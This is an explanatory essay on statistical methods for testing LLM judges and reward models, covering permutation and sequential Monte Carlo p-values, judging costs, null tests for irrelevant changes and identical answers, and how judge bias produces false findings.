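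If only one response in the batch passes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%, its p-value must be at most 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012, so B must be at least 81,919. Running B shuffles separately for each of the 4,096 responses takes about 336 million judge calls. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024) gives the general rule that M tests at level α need roughly M²/α shuffles in total, so doubling the batch quadruples the number of shuffles.

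The test needs the most re-pairings when only one response passes. If 410 responses pass together, the p-value limit rises to 0.005, and 199 re-pairings per response are enough. That is still about 815,000 calls, and the developer doesn't know in advance how many responses will pass.

The batch also has too few prompts. Each response can be paired with only 511 other prompts, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/512, and the procedure must accept at least 160 responses or none. Accepting just one response would require about 82,000 other prompts.

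### Sharing one pool of null scores

Another design collects 81,919 mismatched scores in total, about 20 per response, and compares every real score with the whole pool. This divides the number of calls by 4,096.

The saving from a shared pool depends on assuming that mismatched scores follow the same distribution whichever response they come from. With separate nulls, a polished response that scores well under any prompt has no advantage, because its score is compared only with its own mismatched scores. A shared pool gives it an advantage by including scores from plainer responses. Suppose mismatched scores average 5 for polished responses and 3 for plain ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If 5% of responses are polished, about half of those would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level even if they had nothing to do with their prompts.

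Subtracting each response's average mismatched score from both its real score and its scores in the pool removes most of this advantage. A pool with 20 correlated scores from each response also provides less information than the same number of independent scores.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Most responses don't need 81,919 comparisons. If 10 of the first 20 shuffled scores are at least as high as the observed score, the p-value is clearly far above the significance threshold. Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published a stopping rule for this in 1991. The analyst chooses a number h in advance and stops once h shuffled scores are at least as high as the observed score. If that takes t shuffles, the p-value is h/t.

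This rule saves work only when the evidence is weak. Fischer and colleagues also stop early when it is strong, by reporting the p-value that would result if every further shuffle went against the response until the count reached h:

p = h / (t + h − L)

L is the number of shuffled scores so far that are at least as high as the observed score. With h = 10 and L = 0, the p-value is 0.1 after 90 shuffles and 0.01 after 990. The p-value is anytime-valid, so testing can stop as soon as it is low enough for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to accept the response.

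Suppose one response in the batch clearly fits its prompt and the other 4,095 do not. With h = 1, each response that doesn't fit needs about 12 calls on average before a mismatched score equals or exceeds its real one. The fitting response needs all 81,919, so the total is about 131,000 calls, compared with 336 million for the fixed design. Stopping early loses no power for a single discovery, because the fixed design also requires that no mismatched score reach the real one.

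When more responses fit, h = 1 is fragile because one unlucky comparison ends the test. Fischer and colleagues found that h = 10 worked well in a wide range of settings. Using h = 10 in this batch would take about 1.3 million calls.

On real data, they tested more than 150,000 locations in brain scans for a response to images. The original analysis used 1,000 permutations per location and rejected 62.8% of the null hypotheses. Their rule with h = 3 needed 411 permutations on average and rejected 62.7%, while h = 1 needed 138 and rejected 61.9%. In a comparison of 54,591 genes, sequential testing cut the running time from more than three and a half days to three and a half minutes. Both studies rejected more than half of the null hypotheses, which kept the Benjamini–Hochberg limit loose and allowed tests of strong cases to stop early. In a batch with few fitting responses, most of the saving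 would come from abandoning tests of the responses that don't fit.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024) developed the more general method behind this rule in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new shuffled score will reach the observed score. If the null hypothesis is true and L of the first t − 1 shuffled scores have reached the observed score, the next one will reach it with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1). This probability sets the fair odds, which make the gambler's wealth an e-value, so the analyst can reject the null hypothesis at level α once the wealth reaches 1/α.

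In a simulation by Fischer and colleagues, one betting strategy made more than three-quarters of its rejections within 180 permutations, but some rejections took up to 10,000. The rule with h = 10 made all of its rejections at permutation 328. This rule is probably better for training, because a GRPO update has to wait for the slowest reward.

The h rule provably controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence, provided the analyst draws the shuffles for each hypothesis independently. The proof does not cover early stopping with a shared pool of shuffles.

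### Extrapolating the tail

Another way to get small p-values is to run perhaps 1,000 shuffles and fit a curve to the largest values. The usual choice is the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes how far values exceed a high threshold. If k of B shuffled values exceed the threshold and the observed value exceeds it by y, then

p = (k/B) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is negative, the curve ends at −σ/ξ, and any observed value beyond that point gets a p-value of exactly zero. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*, fix this by forcing the fitted curve to extend past the observed value. Their simulations with standard two-sample tests gave accurate p-values without zeros.

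The p-value can still depend heavily on the fitted shape ξ. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shuffled values exceed the threshold, the scale σ is 1 and the observed excess is 3. The p-value is then 0.0004 if ξ = −0.25 and 0.005 if ξ = 0, where the formula becomes exponential.

The method suits a continuous statistic, such as a batch average or the output of a trained reward model, but not a single score from a judge that grades from 1 to 10. With such a score, ties at the top still limit how small the p-value can be, and there is no tail beyond 10 to extrapolate.

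### Judging fewer pairs

A developer who only wants to know whether the judge responds to the prompt at all can use a small sample, such as 64 prompts with one rollout each. The judge scores all 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of prompt and rollout. The scores for any re-pairing can then be looked up in a table, so 100,000 shuffles need no more judge calls than 19. Filling the table takes 4,032 new calls, about as many as one ordinary batch. Running this check on one batch in 50 adds about 2% to the number of judge calls, but a problem that starts just after one check can go unnoticed for almost 50 steps.

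One can also score part of a table and predict the rest with an item-response model. These models come from exam research, where a result depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) applied one to 30 "agents", language models with different prompts and settings, including some that deliberately distorted their answers. In the main experiment, the agents summarized 200 texts, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether pairs of responses came from the same agent. An agent's score on a text was the judge's Youden's J on this task, averaged over comparisons with the other 29 agents.

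The model for the score of agent i on text j is

sᵢⱼ = θᵢ − bⱼ + noise

where θᵢ is the agent's ability and bⱼ is the text's difficulty. Most item-response models pass this difference through an S-shaped curve. The "identity link" uses it directly, with limits at −1 and 1. If agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 0.3 on one text, and A scores 0.1 on another, the model predicts −0.1 for B on the second text. The full table has 6,000 scores, but the model has only 230 parameters.

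Robertson fitted the model to 33% of the scores, with at least three for every agent and every text. The root-mean-square error on held-out scores rose from 0.111 with dense data to 0.117. The ranking of the agents barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.972 between the sparse and dense fits. The error rose by 0.003 in translation and 0.006 in peer review, with correlations of 0.983 and 0.950.

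This accuracy is good enough for ranking agents but less suitable for estimating individual scores, because the error of 0.117 is more than a third of the scores' standard deviation of 0.31. The identity link improved prediction only slightly. In a separate comparison at the same coverage, its error was 0.121, compared with 0.123 for the usual logistic curve.

Robertson reports three times fewer evaluations, counting each score as one evaluation. The number of judge calls falls by less, because each score still averages comparisons with 29 other agents. If 10 of the 30 agents need a score on a text, and each comparison counts toward both agents, the judge has to make 245 of the 435 possible comparisons, a reduction of 44% rather than 67%.

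One could fit the model only to mismatched pairs, then test whether real pairs score higher than it predicts. This would also correct a shared pool for polished responses and lenient prompts. Predicted scores should not fill the gaps in a re-pairing test, because the model only adds a part for the response to a part for the prompt and so leaves out any effect of how well the two match. By Robertson's sampling rule, the batch of 4,096 responses would need about 62,000 mismatched scores to fit the model, plus separate ones to form the null distribution. Robertson did not test whether the model works for comparing real pairs with mismatched ones.

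### What the calls cost

The training experiment in *Autorubric* ran for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt. Judging the rollouts with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. At that price, re-judging every rollout under 19 other prompts would add about $230. Separate nulls fine enough to detect a single response in each batch of 256 would cost about $61,000.

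A null distribution costs more when responses are longer or the judge is more expensive. *TherapyGym* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade 17,920 therapy conversations of ten turns each, at an estimated cost of $576, or about 3 cents per conversation. Grading nineteen re-pairings of each conversation would cost about $11,000.

Small self-hosted judges are much cheaper. *SeekJudge* (2026) prices them at $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At those rates, the tokens in *TherapyGym* would have cost about $8, although a small model may not grade therapy well. *SeekJudge* also treats opening text shared by several requests as almost free, because the server can reuse its earlier computation. A developer could therefore put the response before the prompt, so that all re-pairings of that response begin with the same text, but the real pairs must use the same order.

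Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report the newest prices in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Jev made 5,003 judgments, each on one criterion, for $0.063 in 29 seconds. Three LLM judges each cost 29 to 325 times as much and took from 14 minutes to an hour and three-quarters. In 27 accuracy comparisons with these judges, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four.

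The table applies their prices to the batch of 4,096 responses, with one criterion per response.

| Design | New judge calls | Smallest p-value | Jev | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled on stored scores | 0 | 1/(B + 1), for the judge | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Separate null for every response | 336 million | 1/81,920 | $4,200 | $123,000 | $1.4 million |
| Every response with every other prompt in the batch | 2.1 million | 1/512 | $26 | $760 | $8,600 |
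| Early stopping with h = 1, one fitting response | 131,000 | 1/81,920 | $1.60 | $48 | $530 |
| Shared pool | 81,919 | 1/81,920 | $1.00 | $30 | $340 |
| All pairs from 64 prompts | 4,032 | 1/(B + 1), for the judge | $0.05 | $1.50 | $17 |

A cheap judge cannot supply the null distribution for an expensive judge's scores, because the two may use the scale differently. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same reports, but its scores averaged 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. Comparing Gemini's real scores with Sonnet's mismatched ones would make the p-values too small.

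A cascade, in which a cheap judge passes uncertain cases to an expensive one, is valid if the same rule for passing cases on applies to real and mismatched pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades starting with Jev could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of nine test datasets. The cascades added little accuracy because the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors had been independent.

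## What have null tests found in reward models and judges?

A null test checks whether a judge reacts when nothing relevant differs, such as when it is given two identical answers or the same prompt with a typo. Most reward models tested this way react to at least some irrelevant changes. A pass is harder to interpret, because a judge can pass by reacting to very little.

### Confidence before and after an irrelevant change

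Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The usual measure, how often a model ranks the two answers correctly, misses models that still get the order right but only just. They therefore measured the model's confidence in the better answer:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

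Here r₁ is the score of the better answer and r₂ the score of the worse one. Suppose a model scores them 2.0 and 1.0, which gives a confidence of 0.73. After someone adds a random web link to the prompt, the scores are 1.8 and 1.4. The order is still correct, but the confidence has fallen to 0.60. (Some of the 26 models are general language models that compare two answers and name a winner. Their confidence is the probability of the correct verdict divided by the combined probability of both verdicts.)

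The test for one model and one kind of change has five steps:

1. Compute the confidence for each of N pairs before and after the change.
2. Subtract the second confidence from the first to get the drop dᵢ for each pair.
3. Compute t = mean(d) / (sd(d)/√N), where sd is the standard deviation.
4. Flip the signs of the drops at random many times, recompute t each time, and get the usual permutation p-value.
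5. Report the effect size, mean(d)/sd(d).

Only a fall in confidence counts as evidence against the model. As with any sign-flip test, the p-value relies on the drops being symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

The effect size is necessary because t equals the effect size times √N. With 10,000 pairs, a negligible effect of 0.02 gives t = 2, which is significant. Zang and colleagues therefore call a model unsuitable only if the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size is above a margin the user chooses.

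They prefer sign flips to an ordinary t-test because the drops were often far from normally distributed. As evidence, they compared both methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normality. Across the 26 models, the sign-flip p-values correlated above 0.85 with the Wilcoxon p-values for every kind of change. For the t-test, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.71.

That contrast is suspiciously large. The sign-flip test and the t-test use the same t statistic and have nearly identical null distributions with a hundred or more pairs, so they should rank the models almost identically. Comparing a two-sided t-test with one-sided alternatives would produce a gap like this one. The sign-flip test is a sensible choice, but a one-sided t-test would probably have led to similar conclusions.

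### Ten changes, 26 models

Five of the changes affect the prompt and five affect the answers. The table gives the number of models whose confidence fell significantly on RM-Bench's chat prompts.

| Part changed | Change | Models with a significant drop (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks around the request | 2 |
| Prompt | Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt | Random username at the end | 12 |
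| Prompt | Random web link at the end | 13 |
| Prompt | Typing errors | 11 |
| Answers | Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Answers | Markdown headings and lists | 9 |
| Answers | Synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Answers | Translation into another language | 22 |
| Answers | Translation plus added detail and structure | 11 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed to remain suitable under both kinds of change, but their results table shows significant drops of both kinds for only 15 models and at least one significant drop for 22. By either count, most models are sensitive to changes that their developers would presumably want them to ignore. Synonyms and translation caused the most widespread drops. The largest single effect was 0.906, for one model's response to Markdown structure.

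The failures depend heavily on the subject. Of the 260 combinations of model and change, 107 had a significant drop on chat prompts, compared with 28 in mathematics and 16 in code. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B showed the opposite pattern, with no significant drops in chat but five in code, more than any other model.

The results also depend on the benchmark. Making the answers longer significantly lowered the confidence of 4 models on the chat prompts in RM-Bench and 20 models on the chat prompts in RewardBench, an older benchmark. A pass therefore applies only to the prompts and answers tested.

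### A correction that uses groups

Ten tests per model create a multiple-testing problem, and the changes to answers seem to cause real drops more often than the changes to prompts do. Zang and colleagues propose a group-aware version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that takes advantage of this. It gives each test i a weight wᵢ, an estimate of the probability that its null hypothesis is true. With L tests, it finds the largest k for which at least k tests satisfy

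pᵢ ≤ αk / (L·wᵢ)

and rejects the null hypothesis for those tests. A smaller weight means a looser limit. The method comes from Li and Barber (2016), in *Multiple testing with the structure adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg algorithm*. If every weight is 1, it is the ordinary procedure.

An analyst can estimate the weights from the large p-values. P-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5, while real effects rarely produce such values. Suppose one of the five answer tests and two of the five prompt tests have p-values above 0.5. The estimated weights are 1/2.5 = 0.4 for the answer tests and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for the prompt tests. At α = 0.05 and k = 5, the ordinary limit is 0.025. Dividing it by the weights gives group-aware limits of 0.0625 for changes to answers and about 0.031 for changes to prompts.

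Weights based on five p-values are very unstable. One more large p-value among the answer tests would double their weight and halve their limit. Li and Barber prove that the false discovery rate exceeds the target only slightly if the analyst restricts how much the weights can adapt to the data, but their result is meant for large numbers of tests. Zang and colleagues adapt a version for dependent tests, which applies here because all ten tests use the same answer pairs. For ten tests and a 5% target, that version's bound on the false discovery rate is above 100% even under the most favorable assumptions, so it guarantees nothing. The correction may still work well in practice.

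### When a drop in confidence is not a fault

The audit assumes that the changes do not affect the relative quality of the answers, but one of the published examples violates this assumption. It asks which day of the week the 23rd falls on if the 1st is a Monday. The original answer correctly says Tuesday. The longer version counts from the wrong day and concludes that it is Wednesday, so a reward model should favor it less.

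Translation may not be an irrelevant change either. In the example, an English answer is translated into Chinese. An English speaker may find neither of two Chinese answers useful, so a smaller gap between their scores is not clearly an error. Since translation and synonyms account for 42 of the 107 significant drops in chat, it would help to know how often human raters also saw less difference between the altered answers.

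Even a real loss of confidence can be harmless under GRPO. If a change halves every gap between scores, the model becomes less confident on every pair it ranks correctly, but the advantages stay the same. An audit that alters both answers in a pair also misses the more damaging case, in which a change affects only some rollouts in a group.

Conversely, a useless model can pass. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a confidence of 0.5 before and after every change, so it would never show a drop.

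### Does the audit predict training results?

Zang and colleagues also trained policies, which most audits don't do. They chose five reward models with low audited risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of Llama-3-8B with PPO. One copy trained in a clean environment, while the other trained on prompts with irrelevant changes and was instructed to answer in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two copies on 100 prompts, with instructions to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, format and language.

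The copy from the altered environment won less often when the reward model's audited risk was higher (Spearman correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy, the more traditional measure, had a correlation of only −0.261 with the same win rates.

This is encouraging, since few audits of reward models come with any training results. If the audit's risk scores were unrelated to the training results, a correlation as strong as −0.881 across ten models would occur in about one in 1,000 studies. But the ten models came from the two ends of the risk scale, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would be among reward models in general. Even if the audit could only tell the five risky models from the five safe ones, and ranked the models within each group at random, the expected correlation would be −0.76.

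The comparison with accuracy is uneven for the same reason. The researchers picked models with very different audited risks, but not models with very different changes in accuracy. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.77 to 0.46, so accuracy could be a fairly good predictor too.

The win rate measures how much the altered environment hurt a policy, not how good the policy was, because each policy competed against a copy trained with the same reward model. A reward model that produced two equally bad policies would score 50%. GPT-5, as the judge, may not fully ignore style and language, and a win rate from 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

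The audit and the training also used the same chat data and the same kinds of change, so the result may not carry over to other settings. Finally, Zang and colleagues set the margin for an acceptable effect size at the largest nonsignificant effect among these ten models. Their cutoff between suitable and unsuitable models therefore still needs a test on new ones. (The choice of margin does not affect the correlation.)

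### Two identical answers

In the study of position effects described earlier, Usami and colleagues also showed judges two copies of the same answer. Identical answers give no grounds for a preference, so the researchers counted any verdict other than a tie as an error. They call these false preferences "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

Their main test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2 and two instructions. The neutral instruction tells the judge to pick the better response, or declare a tie if the two are substantially equivalent. The strict instruction lets the judge pick a winner only if one response has a material advantage, and requires a tie if the evidence is insufficient. Qwen3.6-35B declared a tie on all 102 identical pairs under both instructions, matching Qwen2.5-32B's perfect record.

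With zero errors in 102 trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.029 at 95% confidence, because a true rate of 0.029 would still produce no errors 5% of the time. To pass, a judge needed an upper bound of at most 0.05. The test uses the binomial distribution and involves no shuffling, because it only checks whether an error rate is below a fixed limit.

Usami and colleagues paired this null test with a utility test. For the same 102 questions, the judge compared a better answer with a worse one of similar length, in both orders. Ties and invalid outputs counted as failures. The judge passed if the lower bound on its success rate was at least 0.75. They later repeated both tests on the same questions with two more judges.

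| Judge | Instruction | Invented preferences (of 102) | Success on different answers | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 0.824 | 0.779 | Passes both |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 0.588 | 0.539 | Misses utility |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 0.873 | 0.833 | Passes both |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 0.794 | 0.745 | Misses utility |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 0.907 | 0.868 | Passes both |
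| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 0.897 | 0.858 | Passes both |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 0.892 | 0.853 | Misses null |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 0.868 | 0.824 | Passes both |

Under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on identical answers but picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time. Under the neutral instruction, gpt-oss-120b was one of the better judges in the table at telling answers apart, but it twice preferred one of two identical answers and failed the null test.

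Of the three misses, the one by Qwen2.5-32B is convincing evidence of a problem, and the other two are weak evidence. Qwen3.6-35B fell short of the utility threshold by 0.005. gpt-oss-120b made two errors on 102 items, a rate of 2%, which is well below the 5% limit, but the upper bound on the rate is 6.0%. A test this small can't reliably clear such a judge, because a judge with a true error rate of 2% would make two or more errors, and so miss the null test, about 61% of the time.

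A larger test with 485 new questions and a different judge, Qwen3.5-35B, gave a similar result. The judge invented no preferences under either instruction, which lowers the upper bound to 0.006. It also passed the utility test under both, choosing the better answer in 86% of comparisons with the neutral instruction and 80% with the strict one. But on the 77 questions about following precise instructions, each judged in both orders, it chose correctly in 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) with the strict instruction, compared with 91 (59%) with the neutral one. A developer who used the strict instruction to train a policy on such tasks would be relying on a poor judge, even though it had passed both tests.

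### Why identical answers are an easy test

A judge can recognize that two texts are identical without being able to assess either. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and built pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, nonblank answers. On all 60 pairs that differed only in wording, it chose a winner in both orders, and in 58 of them it chose the same position twice. Answers that meet the same requirements may still differ in quality, but a preference that follows position is an error even if they do.

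The same judge also chose a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty or two blank answers. Combining all 120 identical pairs would give an error rate of 67%, which matches neither the rate for ordinary text nor the rate for blank answers. Empty or blank answers are worth checking separately because a policy can produce an empty rollout.

Code makes a harder null test possible, because a program can verify that two different answers are equivalent. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming problems with limited sets of inputs and checked every one. Three judges compared two correct programs with different code and declared a tie in both orders on all 96 problems, under both instructions. They also passed the utility test by preferring a correct program to a faulty one. A judge can therefore do well on both tests, at least on simple problems where correctness alone determines which program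 is better.

### Fewer false preferences, more ties

Strict instructions pass null tests by making ties more common, and the extra ties do not fall only on pairs that deserve them. For Qwen2.5-32B, the change from the neutral to the strict instruction had these effects on the 204 comparisons of different answers:

| Instruction | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
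| Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |

When the strict judge did pick a winner, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the neutral judge. The strict instruction is better overall if a tie is less than about 0.27 times as bad as a wrong or invalid verdict. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict instruction increased both ties (from 3 to 14) and wrong choices (from 23 to 28), so there is no such trade-off.

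In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found the same side effect in stronger judges while studying a bias toward answers that display citations. They gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also had source labels and evidence blocks, so the correct verdict was a tie. On questions from HotpotQA, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Source labels alone had a much stronger effect than added text, so extra length did not explain the preference.

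The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations. Zhao and colleagues tried five instructions of increasing strictness. Under the mildest, a judge in the worst case preferred a weaker answer with citations to a slightly more specific one without them in 50.5% of comparisons. Under the strictest, this fell to zero. The judges also remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was right and the other wrong.

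Stricter instructions made the judges less accurate on pairs with a moderate difference in quality. In 100 such pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one had citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100. As the instructions became stricter, the judges called more of these pairs ties, and for some judges this began well before the strictest instruction.

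Many GRPO groups will contain differences of this size, with several rollouts reaching the same conclusion by better and worse routes. Extra ties would hide those differences. Ties were already common without strict instructions in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data, where the highest-scoring answer tied with at least one other 99% of the time.

A better remedy is to remove the irrelevant feature before judging. Zhao and colleagues used one model call to strip the citations from both answers while keeping their reasoning, and a second call to compare the results. This restored accuracy on the moderate pairs to between 96.5% and 100%, but it requires an extra call per comparison. It also depends on the first call leaving the substance unchanged, which *Reward Auditor* also assumes about its own changes.

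### Tests in which the score should fall

A constant judge passes every null test, so an audit also needs cases in which the right response is a change. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, proposed a test of this kind. If someone gradually corrupts the input, a model that uses the input should do worse and worse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the model's performance on clean inputs.
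2. Add noise at several levels, from mild to severe, and measure performance five times at each level.
3. Fit a straight line to performance as a function of the noise level.
4. Test whether the slope is negative, and trust the model on this task only if it is significantly so.

The null hypothesis is that performance does not fall, so here a rejection is a favorable result for the model. Khomiakov and Frellsen tested the slope with a standard t-test. To avoid assuming normal errors, an analyst could instead shuffle the noise levels among the runs and recompute the slope after each shuffle.

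Khomiakov and Frellsen applied the test to GPT-5-mini. Noise in the form of missing words, swapped letters and typing errors significantly reduced its accuracy on all four text datasets. On tables of numbers, accuracy fell significantly for only 49 of 138 classification datasets and 5 of 21 regression datasets. The researchers suggest that when noise makes no difference, the model may rely on memorized associations or other shortcuts.

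That is only one explanation. A model that already performs at chance level on clean data has no room to get worse. Noise in the numeric columns will also have little effect if the answer depends mainly on other columns. Five runs per level may also be too few to detect a small decline. Some of the 49 successes may also be due to luck, since each dataset was tested with two types of noise and 17 of the 49 showed a significant decline with only one of them.

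Khomiakov and Frellsen looked for confirmation in accuracy on the clean data, where the median was 0.618 for datasets on which noise had no significant effect and 0.691 for those on which it did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.036 to 0.186, so the data are compatible with no difference. Even a real difference could arise because accuracy that starts low has less room to fall when noise is added.

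The experiment also differs from reward judging because GPT-5-mini was sorting inputs such as film reviews into categories, not grading another model's answers. An equivalent test for a reward judge would lower an answer's quality in known steps and check whether the judge detects the decline. Usami and colleagues wrote tasks with five requirements that allow this, because removing requirements one at a time makes an answer progressively worse.

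When one answer met all the requirements and the other met none, all three judges in that experiment always chose correctly. When the answers differed by one requirement, Qwen2.5-14B was still always right, Qwen2.5-32B was right 94% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right 61% of the time. Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a strict instruction, and its rate of invented preferences between equally complete answers fell from 26% to zero. But it also detected one missing requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it declared ties instead.

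## Why can a valid test on judge scores support a false claim?

A permutation test on judge scores checks whether two policies' scores differ, not whether their answers differ in quality. If the judge prefers one policy's style, it gives the two policies different scores even when their answers are equally good. The null hypothesis of equal scores is then false, and a valid test should reject it. The claim becomes false when someone reports that rejection as a difference in quality.

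Suppose two policies answer the same prompts equally well, but policy B uses more headings, and the judge scores its answers 0.2 points higher on average. The paired score differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. A two-sided sign-flip test at the 5% level would then give roughly these results:

| Prompts | Chance of rejecting | Typical 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% | −0.58 to 0.98 |
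| 100 | 17% | −0.19 to 0.59 |
| 400 | 52% | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| 1,600 | 98% | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.16 to 0.24 |

B's true lead in quality is zero. More prompts reduce the chance error but not the judge's bias of 0.2 points, so the wrong conclusion looks increasingly certain.

*Autorubric* compares two research assistants, and only one of its two judges found a significant lead. The 95% intervals for the lead overlap (0.027 to 0.117 and −0.025 to 0.097), so the judges may not really disagree. Scoring more questions would show whether they disagree, but not which judge is closer to the truth.

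A permutation test that compares judge scores with human labels, like the one by Lei and colleagues, comes closer to testing quality, but it cannot show whether the scores are on the right scale.

### Why high agreement can mean more false findings

Researchers often check a judge against a sample of human ratings, report how well the two agree, and then run their tests on the raw judge scores. Arawjo simulated this practice while developing evalstats. The simulated groups had equal human scores, but the judge's scores had various kinds of bias and noise, so any significant difference in judge scores between groups was a false positive.

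On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range labeled "almost perfect" in a popular guideline. This was true for most agreement measures, including quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores. On pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement did lower the rate, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

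The reason is that noise lowers agreement but also hides bias. Suppose human scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 for two policies. The judge's score is the human score plus random noise, and policy B also gets a bonus b. With n answers per policy, the expected test statistic for the difference in means is

z = b × r × √(n/2)

where r is the correlation between human and judge scores within each policy's answers. With b = 0.3 and n = 200, this is 3r. The test then finds a false difference 15% of the time if r is 0.3, 44% if r is 0.6, and 77% if r is 0.9. The correlation gives no warning of the bonus, because adding a constant to all of B's scores leaves r unchanged.

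Rounding explains why the risk on five-point ratings falls again near perfect agreement. If a judge has no noise and rounds to whole points, a bonus of a third of a point disappears. With some noise, the bonus makes more scores round up than down. On a seven-point scale, half a point is a smaller share of the spread in scores, and the risk peaks at a higher agreement, between 0.92 and 0.95. With pass/fail verdicts, bias can only appear as wrong verdicts, which directly lower agreement.

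### A false finding from real essays

Arawjo also showed the problem with real data, using 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from six providers scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores agreed with the human ratings at a kappa of 0.66, which is "substantial agreement" by the same guideline.

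The judge scores nevertheless differed between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairwise comparisons were significant after Holm's correction. The models overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06 points. Averaging six judges' scores did not help because averaging cannot remove a bias the judges share.

A test that used the 120 human ratings to correct the judge scores gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays to rate, and the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of them. The uncorrected test gives the same false result every time because it doesn't use the human ratings. Arawjo picked the four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a carefully checked panel can fail this way, but not how often it does.

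Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated comparison, new instructions raised the quality of an assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The judge was biased toward long feedback, so its scores fell by 0.08 points, even though its agreement with human ratings was 0.83. Correcting the estimate with human ratings for 15 items per version gave a gain of 1.43 points.

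### Correcting an acceptance rate

The simplest correction applies to a judge that accepts or rejects each answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is its true-positive rate, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The accepted answers include correct ones and wrong ones, so

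p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 60% of answers. The estimated share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4/0.7, or 57.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 571 are correct, and the judge accepts 514 of them. It also accepts 86 of the 429 wrong answers, for a total of 600. The formula corrects the average but not the individual rewards, because it does not identify which 86 of the accepted answers are wrong.

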